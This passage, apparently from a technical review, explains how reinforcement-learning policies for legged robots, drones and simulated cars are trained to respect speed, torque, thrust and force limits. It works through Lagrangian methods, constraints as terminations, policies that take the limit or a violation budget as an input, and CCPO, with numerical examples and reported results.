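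One remedy is to make the multiplier depend on the current excess as well as the accumulated excess. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) compares its own method with CPPOPID, a 2020 algorithm that does this with a proportional-integral-derivative controller. In the example above, adding 0.01 times the current excess to the multiplier stops the cost from rising above 35 and keeps it within 2.5 steps of the budget from round 4 onwards. The engineer must then choose an extra constant, and Hazra and colleagues consider Lagrangian methods very sensitive to such settings.

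Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, point out that the multiplier λ can grow very large and make learning unstable if an untrained policy takes a long time to satisfy the constraint. To prevent this, they divide the combined score by 1 + λ, so the two weights always add up to 1. A multiplier of 9 gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and a multiplier of 99 gives 0.99 and 0.01.

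Bohez and colleagues also swap the usual roles of reward and cost, making task success the constraint and minimising a cost such as control effort. In three simulated benchmark tasks, the policy had to earn an average reward of at least 0.9 per step, out of a possible 1, while using as little force as possible. This approach suits quantities with no fixed limit, such as energy use or wear, but works less well for a maximum joint speed, because the slowest motion that achieves the required success may still be too fast.

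### Constrained policy optimisation

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation. At each update, this algorithm looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those that are close to the current policy and whose estimated cost is within the budget. A policy counts as close if its average KL divergence from the current policy, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is no more than a small number ρ. The algorithm uses this search instead of gradually adjusting a multiplier from one round to the next.

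The estimates are reliable only near the current policy, so the new policy can still exceed the budget. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far:

J_C ≤ d + √(2ρ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

The term ε is the largest change in expected discounted cost, up or down, that results in any state from following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards. With ρ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying ε is about 1,400, so even an ε of 0.01 allows a cost 14 above the budget. The guarantee covers every update during training, which was new for neural network policies, but it is loose and applies only to expected cost.

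The method also works best when it starts from a policy that already complies. Bohez and colleagues rejected it because an untrained policy cannot yet meet a constraint on task success. A speed limit is easier to meet at the start, because a robot that barely moves already satisfies it. Hazra and colleagues add that the method needs heavy computation and that approximation errors reduce its performance.

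### Multipliers for individual states

A single multiplier applies the same pressure in every situation, although exceeding a speed limit may increase the reward only in some, such as running downhill. It also lets the policy offset violations at some moments with compliance at others. Bohez and colleagues give the example of a walking robot that meets a minimum average speed by alternating between moving fast and moving slowly.

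Their solution gives each state s its own multiplier, λ(s). A robot has too many states to store a separate number for each, so a neural network computes the multiplier from the state, on the assumption that similar states need similar multipliers. The solution also replaces the single bound on the average over whole episodes with a minimum expected future reward that must be met from every state the policy visits.

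This constraint is stricter than an average over episodes, but it still does not control each step separately. For a required reward of 0.9 per step and γ = 0.99, the minimum discounted future total is 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90. A policy that earns nothing on one step and 0.91 on every later step has a total of 90.09, so it satisfies the constraint even on the step where it earns nothing. A bound on future speed violations would likewise permit a brief violation if it fits within the allowance for the steps that follow.

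The requirement may also be impossible to meet in some states. Bohez and colleagues mention a pendulum that has to swing up before it can balance. No multiplier can make the policy earn the balancing reward during the swing, so the bound itself would have to depend on the state.

### Ending the stream of reward

Many recent studies of legged robots use a simpler method, called constraints as terminations, which needs no separate estimate of future cost. When the robot exceeds a limit, the policy loses all its future reward with a probability that grows with the excess. Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024), in *SoloParkour*, used it to train a small quadruped to climb, leap and crawl. The policy maximises

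E[ Σ γ^t · (1 − δ_0)(1 − δ_1) … (1 − δ_t) · r_t ]

where δ_t is the termination probability at step t:

δ_t = the largest value, over all constraints i, of p_i · min(c_i / m_i, 1)

Here c_i is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or zero if it complies. m_i is a running estimate of the largest recent violation of that limit, and p_i is the highest termination probability the engineer allows for violating it.

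For example, suppose a joint with a limit of 1.0 rad/s moves at 1.1 rad/s, the largest recent excess is 0.4 rad/s, and p is 0.25. The termination probability is 0.25 × 0.1/0.4, or 6.25%. If the expected total reward from this step onwards would otherwise be 100, it falls by 6.25. A linear hinge penalty with a weight of 62.5 per rad/s would cause the same loss.

The engineer does not have to choose that weight, which equals p times the expected future reward divided by the largest recent excess. It therefore doubles if the task reward doubles. It also doubles if the largest recent excess falls from 0.4 to 0.2 rad/s, so the pressure increases as the policy improves. However, the pressure is weak wherever the expected future reward is small. Because only the largest termination probability counts, breaking a second limit at the same time may add no further penalty.

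Engineers who use this method call a constraint soft if p is below 1 and hard if p equals 1. "Hard" describes the strength of the training pressure and does not guarantee that the trained policy will always stay within the limit. Even in training, a violation of a hard constraint is certain to remove all future reward only when it reaches the recent maximum. A collision always meets that condition because it either happens or does not. If a contact force is 1 N over its limit and the largest recent excess is 50 N, the probability of losing all future reward is only 2%.

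### Measured violations on legged robots

Chane-Sane and colleagues list 15 constraints in *SoloParkour* and treat only two as hard: collisions of the knees or body, and the contact force on each foot. Joint velocity, joint acceleration, torque and joint position limits are all soft. For the soft constraints, p rises during training, so the policy can discover agile movements before the pressure to comply becomes strong. They also take the square root of each violation to make training less sensitive to extreme values. As a side effect, small violations have more influence. An excess of 1% of the recent maximum produces 10% of the maximum termination probability instead of 1%.

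In simulation, torque violations stayed under 4% on most levels of the obstacle course, counting only runs in which the robot completed the level. Removing the constraints from the last stage of training let the robot complete more of the course but greatly increased violations. On the real robot, the policies succeeded in 85% of climbs, 70% of leaps and 100% of crawls. The constraints did not include a limit on battery current, and in the hardware tests the policy probably drew more current than the batteries could supply, which may have damaged them.

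The same method can give very different results for different limits on the same robot. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, a simulated quadruped with an arm walks under lunar gravity and moves its gripper to a target. The maximum termination probability is the same for all soft constraints and rises gradually from 5% to 25% during training. The researchers ran 5,000 ten-second episodes on easy terrain and compared the policy with one trained without the soft constraints. The table gives the share of time spent in violation.

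| Limit | With soft constraints | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Leg joint speed, 30 rad/s | 0.0% | 4.89% |
| Knee torque, 35 N·m | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Leg joint deviation from the default pose, 0.4 rad | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Body speed, 0.25 m/s | 11.58% | 22.66% |

The method nearly eliminated violations of the joint speed and torque limits, but it only halved violations of the body speed limit, which the robot still exceeded for more than a second per episode on average. The researchers attribute this to a conflict with the task. The most distant targets were 2.5 m ahead, and a robot that never exceeds 0.25 m/s needs the whole ten-second episode to travel that far. On steep hills, the share of time spent above the body speed limit rose to 15.14%.

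The excesses in body speed were probably small. At the full termination probability of 25% per step, one second over the limit would leave less than a millionth of the future reward, so a policy that had learned to maximise reward would probably avoid it. However, the researchers measured the duration of each violation, not its size, and they describe soft constraints as strong preferences rather than guarantees.

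The 5,000 episodes had no recorded violations of the three hard constraints: contact with any part other than the feet, a tilt beyond 90 degrees, and a foot impact above 150 N. At 95% confidence, the true violation rate on this terrain is therefore below about 0.06% per episode.

Constraints as terminations can also limit contact force, which a cap on commanded speed cannot do by itself. In *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025) used this method to limit the force on each foot to 25 N for Solo12, a small quadruped, and to 1.5 times body weight for the H1 humanoid. They trained a low-level policy to imitate example motions within the force limit, then a second policy to direct the first towards a target. For the quadruped imitating computer-generated motions, the constraint cut the share of time in violation from 0.66% to 0.04% in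 simulation. In the other five comparisons, which covered both robots, another set of motions and a different imitation method, the share fell by factors of about 4 to 36. The force limit applied only while the low-level policy was learning, but the robots still largely stayed within it when the second policy was directing the first.

These figures come from the best of five training runs in each case. On the real Solo12, the researchers measured accuracy and falls but not contact forces. They observed that policies trained with the limit were gentler, while one trained without it jumped towards the target and tended to trigger a motor fault that shut the robot down.

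The strictest version ends the training episode at any violation, as *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* does. The researchers chose it because some violations would be irrecoverable on the real robot. Too much current triggers a protective shutdown, and landing too fast can break the frame. The limits cover joint position, wheel speed, motor torque, total mechanical power and vertical speed at touchdown, but the paper does not give their values.

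How well this worked depended heavily on the reference motion. The first reference motion for the front flip broke the joint limits, and a policy that imitated it completed only 49% of simulated episodes without termination. The researchers then recorded the motion of a trained policy and used it as the reference for the next policy, which completed 93%. The remaining 7% includes falls and departures from the reference motion, so the violation rate was at most 7%. On the real robot, three recorded flips stayed within the joint limits, but three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate.

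### What a budget of 25 allows

Researchers often compare constrained training algorithms on simulated benchmarks. The velocity tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used collection, reward simulated bodies such as a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid for running fast. Each step above a speed threshold adds 1 to the episode's cost. The designers set the threshold at half the speed that a PPO agent reaches without constraints, so the reward conflicts with the limit. Researchers often count an agent as compliant if its average cost per episode is at most 25.

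A full episode has 1,000 steps, so an agent can spend 25 steps, or 2.5% of its time, over the limit and still comply. At 50 decisions a second, that would be half a second in a 20-second episode. If the robot falls and the episode ends after 500 steps, the same 25-step budget allows it to spend 5% of its time over the limit.

The budget does not limit how far the agent exceeds the threshold, because a step at 1% over counts the same as a step at 100% over. It also does not limit the violation rate. An agent that speeds for 25 steps in every episode stays within the budget, and so does one that speeds for the whole of one episode in 40. Guaranteeing a violation rate of at most 1% would require a budget of 0.01 steps, which is 2,500 times smaller.

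Discounting can loosen the requirement further. The formal definition of a CMDP sets the budget on the discounted cost. At γ = 0.99, an agent that is always over the limit has a discounted cost of only about 100, so a budget of 25 would allow an agent to exceed the limit about a quarter of the time.

Hazra and colleagues tested their algorithm, IP3O, on four of these bodies with a budget of 25. IP3O adds a penalty to PPO's objective that begins before the cost reaches the budget. Above the budget, each unit of cost carries a fixed weight of 20. Below it, the weight is 20 · exp(−g/α), where g is the distance to the budget and α is a setting. With α = 0.5, as in these tests, the weight is 2.7 at one unit below the budget and 0.37 at two units below. The weight depends only on the current cost, so it does not lag as a multiplier does.

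The early penalty keeps the best policy slightly inside the budget. If each step over the limit adds one unit of reward, as in the earlier example, the reward and the penalty balance at a cost of about 23.5. However, the paper's theory requires the fixed weight of 20 to be at least as large as the multiplier at the optimal solution, and an engineer does not know that multiplier in advance.

In the velocity tests, IP3O had the lowest cost violations overall among the constrained algorithms. Two competitors earned more reward on the ant and the "half-cheetah", a two-legged runner, but failed to find a policy within the budget. Lowering α to 0.1 raised the reward but led to frequent violations, and raising it above 0.5 did little to improve compliance. Hazra and colleagues judge compliance by average cost, so their comparison does not show how many episodes contained a violation or how far the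 agents exceeded the threshold.

Yang and colleagues also apply a penalty before the expected cost reaches the budget, but theirs is a logarithmic barrier. Its weight is 1/(τg), capped at τ, where τ is a setting and g is the distance below the budget. With τ = 10, the weight is 0.1 at one unit below the budget, 1 at a tenth of a unit below, and 10 from a hundredth of a unit below onwards, including above the budget. A larger τ lets the policy work closer to the budget but makes the penalty rise more abruptly. The method also adds a bonus near the boundary to encourage exploration that reduces cost. Yang and colleagues report markedly fewer violations and stable training, but this penalty too acts on the expected cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit.

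With all of these methods, the engineer doesn't have to search for a penalty weight, although settings such as κ, p, α and τ still affect how well the policy complies. The multipliers and termination rules act only during training, so once the robot is in use, compliance depends on what the network has learned. Lowering the lunar robot's body speed limit from 0.25 to 0.20 m/s would also mean retraining the policy.

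## Giving the limit to the policy as an input

Retraining a policy for every new limit is impractical when the limit depends on the payload, the battery or who is nearby. A model-predictive controller doesn't need retraining. At every step, it uses a model of the robot to search for the best commands over a short horizon, and the limits are explicit numbers in this search. An operator can lower the controller's maximum acceleration at deployment by changing the constraints in its model, as Bauersfeld, Kaufmann and Scaramuzza (2022) point out in *User-Conditioned Neural Control Policies for Mobile Robotics*.

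A policy trained for a single limit has no single number that can be changed to adjust that limit, because training has spread the limit's effect across thousands of network weights. One option is to train a separate policy for each setting. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) does this for a drone, with policies for soft speed limits of 3, 4 and 5 m/s and another with no limit. A conditioned policy replaces these with one network that receives the limit as an input.

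### The training recipe

Training a conditioned policy changes the ordinary procedure in a few places:

1. At the start of each episode, draw a limit L at random from the training range.
2. Add L to the observation at every step, usually rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.
3. Make the reward or the simulator depend on L. For example, start a reward penalty at L, or have the simulator cut off any command above L.
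4. Train one policy on episodes from the whole range.
5. At deployment, let an operator or a planning program set L.

The same method works for a contact-force limit, as in *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026), or for a cost budget.

The input only gives the policy information, but compliance comes from step 3. The earlier robot receives its speed v as reward and loses w·max(0, v − L) above the limit L. With w above 1, the best speed is L whatever value L takes, so the policy earns more reward by using the input. If the penalty started at a fixed speed of 1 while L varied in the observation, the best speed would always be 1 and the policy would gain nothing from the input. The input also can't make up for a weak penalty. With w = 0.9, the best speed is the motor's maximum for every L.

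A penalty that works at one limit may also be too weak at another. With a squared hinge penalty of weight 5, the best speed is 0.1 above the limit, which is 10% over a limit of 1 but 50% over a limit of 0.2.

The value network also needs the limit L as an input. PPO compares each action with the average outcome that this network predicts. Without L, the prediction would average over tight and loose limits, so most actions in a tight-limit episode would look worse than expected even when the policy complied. Bauersfeld and colleagues therefore give the value network the same inputs as the policy.

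Operators may want to change the limit while the robot is moving. If L drops from 2 to 1 m/s while the robot travels at 2 m/s, the robot exceeds the new limit until it slows down. A policy trained only on episodes with a fixed limit has not been trained on such changes, so some training episodes should change the limit partway through.

### A quadrotor with an adjustable thrust limit

Bauersfeld and colleagues describe their controller as the first learned controller that lets a user continuously adjust a mobile robot's agility. The user sets a maximum thrust-to-weight ratio, which is the propellers' total thrust divided by the drone's weight. At a ratio of 1, a drone can only just hover. The 0.8-kg test drone can reach 4.5, and the main experiments covered settings from 1.6 to 4.5.

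The policy outputs a total thrust and a set of rotation rates, which a low-level controller then tracks. The researchers trained it with PPO in simulation to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. The reward pays for progress towards the next gate and for keeping the camera pointed at it, and subtracts 5 for a crash. It also subtracts a penalty that depends on the user's setting:

p = max( λ₄ · exp( λ₅ (c_cmd − c_lim) / c_max ) − 1, 0 )

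Here c_cmd is the commanded thrust, c_lim the thrust that the setting allows and c_max the most the drone can produce, all divided by the drone's mass. With λ₄ = 1, the penalty is zero up to the limit and then rises exponentially. The penalty starts below the limit if λ₄ is larger and above it if λ₄ is smaller. Like a linear hinge, it has a kink where it starts, so if it is steep enough, it can be optimal for the commanded thrust to go no higher than that point. The penalty applies to the commanded thrust and discourages exceeding the limit but doesn't prevent it.

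The study compares three ways of feeding the setting, ζ, into the network. The simplest, concatenation, appends ζ to the observation o, so the first layer computes W·o + u·ζ + b, where W, u and b are learned. A given setting adds the same offset at this layer whatever the drone is doing, and later layers have to turn that offset into a change of behaviour.

A network with separate heads shares its early layers and then uses one of several output sections, each for a different setting. This design needs a fixed list of settings, so the setting can't be adjusted continuously.

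The third design is feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), a method from research on answering questions about images. It inserts an extra operation between two layers of the network:

h′ = γ₁(ζ) ⊙ h + γ₂(ζ)

The vector h holds the outputs of the earlier layer, ⊙ multiplies element by element, and training determines how the scale γ₁ and the shift γ₂ depend on the setting. FiLM can therefore change how strongly the policy reacts to an observation. Suppose one element of h measures how urgently the drone should accelerate towards a gate. A scale of 0.4 at a low thrust setting and 1.2 at a high one would make the reaction three times as strong at the high setting. Bauersfeld and colleagues also tested an augmented version that feeds ζ directly into the policy as well.

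They evaluated each design at 14 evenly spaced settings on the Split-S, the most complex of their three tracks. For comparison, they trained a separate policy for each setting. The table shows how much slower the conditioned policies flew than these.

| Design | Form of the setting | Average extra lap time | Largest extra lap time | Completed a lap at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented FiLM | Continuous | 0.54% | 1.62% | Yes |
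| Concatenation | Continuous | 2.63% | 3.52% | No |
| FiLM | Continuous | 2.80% | 3.64% | Yes |
| Separate heads | Discrete | 3.23% | 4.23% | No |
| Concatenation | Discrete | 3.25% | 5.98% | No |
| Augmented FiLM | Discrete | 3.82% | 4.69% | No |

At the lowest setting, every design except the two continuous FiLM versions crashed into the ground. In real flights on the same track, the augmented FiLM policy was 1.91% slower than the single-setting policies on average and 6.98% slower at worst. The concatenation policy was 4.52% slower on average and 10.43% slower at worst.

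### What the lap times establish

The experiment is good evidence that making the limit adjustable reduces speed only slightly. Even plain concatenation lost less than 3% on average in simulation. The setting also had a clear effect on the real drone, whose lap time on a figure-of-eight track rose from 2.93 seconds at a ratio of 4.5 to 4.59 at 1.8 and 6.52 at 1.13.

The ranking of the designs is less certain, because each figure in the table comes from the best of three training runs. In a separate test of network size, the augmented FiLM policy averaged 2.09% over three runs at the size the researchers adopted, and between 2.22% and 5.14% at other sizes. Its average differs from its best run by about as much as its best run differs from concatenation's. Standard FiLM was also slightly slower than concatenation, although it did complete the lowest setting.

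Bauersfeld and colleagues report lap times, speeds and the accuracy of the camera's direction, but not how often the drone exceeded its thrust limit. Lap time is a poor substitute because a drone that exceeds its limit flies faster. On the square track, the conditioned policy beat the single-setting policies by 4.60% on average. The researchers suggest that it combined experience from different settings, which is plausible, but slightly exceeding the thrust limit would have had the same effect. In the real flights on that track, raising the ratio from 1.8 to 2.7 cut the lap time from 4.31 to 3.27 seconds. At that rate, a lap 4.6% faster would take only about 7% more thrust.

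A change in thrust can also have little effect on lap time. On the same track, raising the ratio from 2.7 to 4.5 increased the permitted thrust by two-thirds but cut lap time by only 0.05 seconds. The study therefore shows that the policy responds to the setting over a wide range, but not how often or how far it exceeds the limit.

### What the input adds when code clips the command

One line of code could enforce this drone's command limit. The policy outputs thrust directly, so the software could replace any request above c_lim with c_lim. Giving the policy the limit as an input would still be useful, because it has to plan for the thrust it will actually get.

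Clipping a policy's commands to a lower limit than it was trained with can make a manoeuvre fail, even though every command complies with the limit. For example, a drone flying level at 10 m/s with a thrust-to-weight ratio of R can brake at g·√(R² − 1) without losing height, where g is the acceleration of gravity. It can stop in about 1.2 m at a ratio of 4.5, but needs about 4.1 m at 1.6. If a policy trained only at 4.5 starts to brake 1.2 m before a turn and the software clips its thrust to 1.6, the drone will still be moving at about 8 m/s when it reaches the turn. It will also lose height, because braking at the higher ratio requires a tilt of 77 degrees, and at that angle the clipped thrust supports only 36% of the drone's weight. (These figures ignore air resistance and the time it takes to tilt.)

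Origer, De Wagter and colleagues (2023) tested this effect in *Guidance & Control Networks for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight* with a network that receives the maximum rotor speed as an input. They trained it to imitate computed optimal trajectories instead of using reinforcement learning, but the planning problem is the same. The drone can't exceed this limit because it is physical, so the only possible error is giving the network the wrong value.

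For the fastest possible landing from 5 m, a drone's rotors should reach full power 0.1 seconds later if their maximum speed is 12,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) than if it is 10,000 rpm. A drone that assumes the higher limit when the lower one is true brakes too late and crashes. Measuring rotor speeds in flight does not prevent this, because by the time the rotors fail to reach the expected speed, the drone should already have started braking.

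An error in the limit matters less in less extreme flying. The researchers capped a real drone's rotors at 11,000 rpm and gave the network limits that were 500 and 1,000 rpm too high. The drone still flew, but it strayed further from the best path as the error grew, mostly in the first lap. They also wrote a program that corrects the input when the rotors fall short of their commanded speed. In one flight, it corrected an initial value of 12,000 rpm to the true limit of 11,300 rpm 0.2 seconds after the start. The program can't correct a value that is too low, because the network then never commands a speed that the rotors can't reach.

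A network trained on a wide range of limits, from 10,500 to 13,000 rpm, flew less consistent laps than one trained on a narrower range, such as 11,000 to 12,000 rpm. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in drone racing in *One Net to Rule Them All*. One network could fly physically different quadcopters, but slightly more slowly than networks trained for each. More variation in training made flight more robust but slower.

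### Speed and acceleration limits in driving and flight

Several recent driving projects use this method to simulate traffic in a town. Copies of one policy drive all the cars, and random settings give the copies different driving styles. These projects show that it matters a lot where the limit is introduced in training.

In *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026), the simulator limits each car's forward acceleration to a maximum between 1.67 and 3.75 m/s². The policy receives this maximum as an input, so it can learn, for example, to wait for a larger gap when it drives a slow car. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, instead multiply every acceleration command by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1 that the policy can't observe, and vary the steering in the same way. Without this hidden variation, their policies made no meaningful progress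 in CARLA, a simulator with more complex vehicle dynamics. Hiding a quantity trains a policy to cope with not knowing it, which suits unmeasured differences between vehicles, but a limit that someone will set on purpose should be given to the policy as an input.

Sisask and colleagues give the policy the weight of its comfort penalty as an input. The penalty applies at every step with an acceleration above 3 m/s², and its weight varies from 0 to 0.01. At the maximum weight, 2.5 seconds of acceleration above the threshold cancels the reward for reaching one waypoint. An operator can use this input to make the policy avoid accelerations above 3 m/s² more or less strongly, but can't set a limit of 2 m/s², because the threshold is fixed.

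In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) give the policy the speed limit as an input. Each simulated car gets a random limit between 5 and 50 m/s and loses 0.1 of reward at every step above it. At ten steps a second, one second of speeding cancels the reward for reaching a goal.

Halving the limit from 20 to 10 m/s, with every other setting unchanged, reduced the car's mean speed from 8.95 to 6.72 m/s. The input clearly affected behaviour, but a mean speed below the limit doesn't rule out violations, and the researchers do not report the share of time above it. Violations of the comfort limits also rose from 0.62 to 4.83 per episode, presumably because the car braked more often to stay under the speed limit. This is a reason to measure violations of all the limits at each setting when one of them is adjustable.

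The training range may have made low limits harder to learn. Limits were drawn uniformly between 5 and 50 m/s, so two-thirds of episodes had a limit above 20 m/s, which rarely affects a car that averages 9 m/s. Only one episode in nine had a limit below 10 m/s. Sampling more often from the range where the limit restricts the task would give the policy more relevant training.

The limit given to the policy can also differ from the limit used in the penalty. In *Pictura*, the policy observes the speed limit of its lane, but the penalty for speeding starts only 2 m/s above it. Training therefore teaches the policy the higher threshold. On a road with a limit of 30 km/h, it can drive at 37 km/h without losing any reward.

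*V-Max* (2025) measures compliance directly for driving, scoring learned and rule-based systems on how well they keep to the speed limit. Seven systems scored between 85.38 and 99.97, where higher is better. A table of completed routes would not show this difference. A conditioned policy needs to be scored this way at several limits, because good compliance at one may not carry over to another.

Some flight projects make the maximum speed adjustable without giving it to the policy as an input. In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the network outputs numbers between −1 and 1, and the software multiplies them by the maximum speeds, so no commanded speed can exceed its maximum. However, an output of 0.5 commands 0.5 m/s when the maximum is 1 m/s and 3 m/s when it is 6 m/s, and the policy has no input that indicates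 which maximum is set.

In simulated flights through obstacles, the drone succeeded in 992 of 1,000 attempts with a maximum speed of 1 m/s and in 878 with a maximum of 6 m/s. Crashes rose from 8 to 110. Part of this increase comes from the higher speed rather than the missing input, because at 6 m/s the drone covers half a metre between decisions and any controller would have less time to react. Testing the same network with and without the maximum as an input would separate the two causes.

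Enforcing a limit on total speed requires scaling the whole velocity vector, because diagonal commands can exceed the limit when each axis is scaled separately. In *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the policy draws its velocity command from a beta distribution, which has fixed end points, and maps it to a permitted range on each of three axes. Even random exploration then stays within the range on each axis, but if each axis allows up to 2 m/s in either direction, a diagonal command can reach about 3.5 m/s.

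### A target speed is not a maximum

Many walking and flying policies already take a speed as an input, but usually as a target. The reward is highest at the commanded speed and falls on both sides of it. *Autonomous UAV Flight Navigation in Confined Spaces* (2025) uses the term exp(−β‖v − v*‖), where v* is the target velocity and β sets how quickly the reward falls. With a target of 1.0 m/s straight ahead, flying in that direction at 0.9 or 1.1 m/s earns the same reward. With a maximum speed, the penalty applies only above it, as with the speeding cost in the Safety Gymnasium tasks, which Yang and colleagues also use.

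A policy that tracks its target speed well is therefore a poor speed limiter, because it spends half its time above the target if its errors are symmetrical. An operator could leave a margin by setting the target below the limit. If the speed varies around the target with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, a target of 0.85 m/s is three standard deviations below a limit of 1.0 m/s. In the earlier calculation, a margin of three standard deviations still led to a violation in about 74% of episodes.

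Accuracy scores for target tracking don't show whether a robot exceeds a limit. *FastStair* (2026) trained a humanoid to climb stairs at commanded speeds of up to 1.6 m/s and tested it at up to 2.0 m/s. One of its measures is the mean absolute error, which counts being 0.1 m/s too slow the same as being 0.1 m/s too fast. That is reasonable for a target speed, but checking a maximum requires measuring only how far the robot goes above it.

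Treating a maximum as a target causes the opposite problem: it pushes the robot to go fast when it should slow down. The humanoid in *Generate, Track, Improve* (2026) follows a commanded speed on open ground but uses its depth cameras to slow down for stairs and boxes, then returns to the commanded speed. This is meant to save the operator from having to command the right speed for each obstacle. On difficult ground, the command works more like an upper limit, but nothing in this behaviour keeps the robot from exceeding it on flat ground.

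*Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) trains a drone with one reward term for tracking a target velocity and a separate penalty for exceeding a maximum speed. *Learning Agile Navigation in Crowded Environments for Quadruped Robots* (2026) gives the policy a range of safe speeds that depends on the direction of travel. A second network predicts these ranges from the movement of nearby obstacles, and a reward term encourages the policy to stay within them. The designers chose this over strict constraints, which they consider often suboptimal. Because the ranges are predictions, a robot that stays within them can still be unsafe if the second network is wrong.

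## Policies that take an allowance of violations as input

The conditioned policies described so far receive a physical limit, such as a maximum thrust or speed. Other methods keep the limit fixed and give the policy a budget for violations, such as the number of steps in which it may exceed the limit. In an early example, *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019), the policy takes a budget as input and outputs an action and the budget for the next step.

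### A budget and a limit are different instructions

Suppose again that a robot's reward equals its speed and that its motor can reach a speed of 2. An episode has 1,000 steps, and each step above the speed limit costs 1. If the robot can change speed instantly, these are the best behaviours under four different instructions:

| Speed limit | Budget (steps) | Best behaviour | Average speed | Top speed |
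|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20 | 20 steps at 2.0, the rest at 1.0 | 1.020 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | Every step at 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 20 steps at 2.0, the rest at 0.8 | 0.824 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | Every step at 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.8 |

Cutting the violation budget from 20 to 0 at a speed limit of 1.0 barely changes the average speed but halves the top speed. Cutting the limit from 1.0 to 0.8 at a budget of 20 lowers the average speed by about a fifth and leaves the top speed at 2.0. Each step above the limit uses the same amount of the budget however fast the robot moves, so the best policy moves at full speed during those steps.

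If a policy was trained with a speed limit of 1.0, an operator can't use the budget to lower the limit to 0.8, because even a budget of 0 permits a speed of 1.0. A budget suits harm that builds up, such as heat in a motor, but a physical limit is better for harm that can happen in an instant.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the remaining part of a cumulative budget and the remaining time to set a threshold on the cost of each action. This threshold is most useful when the cost grows with the size of the violation. A budget of 20 spread evenly over 1,000 steps allows a cost of 0.02 per step, which would rule out every violation if each one costs 1.

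### How constraint-conditioned policy optimisation works

The simplest way to train a policy for many budgets is to add the budget to the observation and use a Lagrangian method. However, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that changing the budget during training can make the multiplier unstable. Different budgets generally need different multipliers, because a tighter budget requires a penalty large enough to deter violations that earn more reward.

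Training may also cover too few budgets. If every training episode has a budget of 20, 40 or 60, the data don't directly determine how the policy should behave at 30. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies trained this way generalised poorly on robots with complicated dynamics. Performance varied widely even at the training budgets, which they attribute to the policy's failure to distinguish between budgets.

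Their alternative, CCPO, first learns to predict the consequences of actions at any budget. A Q function gives the expected discounted total of future reward, or of future cost, after taking action a in state s. CCPO splits each Q function into two parts:

Q(s, a | ε) = ψ(s, a) · z(ε)

Here ε is the budget, ψ is a list of M features that depend only on the state and action, and z is a list of M weights that depend only on the budget. Suppose an action has the features (10, 0.5) and the weights are (1, ε). Its expected future cost is then 10 + 0.5ε, which is 20 at a budget of 20, 30 at a budget of 40, and 25 at a budget of 30 that was not used in training. Data from every training budget helps to learn the same features, so the method only has to interpolate the weights, which depend on a single number, the budget.

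CCPO then computes a better action distribution for each of many budgets, including budgets for which it has collected no episodes:

q(a | s, ε) ∝ π(a | s, ε) · exp( (Q_r − λQ_c) / η )

π is the current policy, Q_r and Q_c are the Q functions for reward and cost, and λ is a multiplier. A smaller η allows a larger change from the current policy. For each budget, a small optimisation problem finds the λ and η that keep the expected cost within the budget and the new distribution close to the old one. The algorithm then uses supervised learning to fit a single policy to all these distributions. Solving the extra optimisation problems makes CCPO more computationally expensive than Lagrangian training.

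For example, suppose the current policy is equally likely to choose a fast action, with an expected reward of 10 and cost of 40, or a slow one, with a reward of 8 and cost of 10, and that η is fixed at 1. At a budget of 40, λ is 0 and the new distribution chooses the fast action 88% of the time, at an average cost of about 36. At a budget of 25, λ is 0.067 and the two actions are equally likely. At a budget of 20, λ is 0.09 and the fast action has a probability of one third. In the last two cases, the policy meets its budget on average but still often chooses the fast action, whose expected cost is well above the budget.

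### The violation bound

Yao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the expected cost can exceed the budget, including at budgets not used to collect data. At a chosen confidence level,

expected cost − ε ≤ k · B(p) · σ · K · √M / N^β(p)

N is the number of training budgets, K is the largest size a cost feature can have, and k is a constant set by the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). The bound rests on three main assumptions:

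- The Q functions of the optimal policy split exactly into features and weights, as above.
- Each weight is a polynomial of degree p in the budget, plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of at most σ.
- The training budgets are evenly spaced across the range of budgets the policy has to handle.

B and β depend on the degree p. Because β increases with p, extra training budgets reduce the bound faster when the model of the weights is more flexible.

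An engineer can't easily use this formula to certify a robot. Measuring σ would require the optimal policy's Q functions, which the algorithm is meant to estimate. The bound also covers only the expected discounted cost, not the cost of a single episode.

### Tests at new budgets

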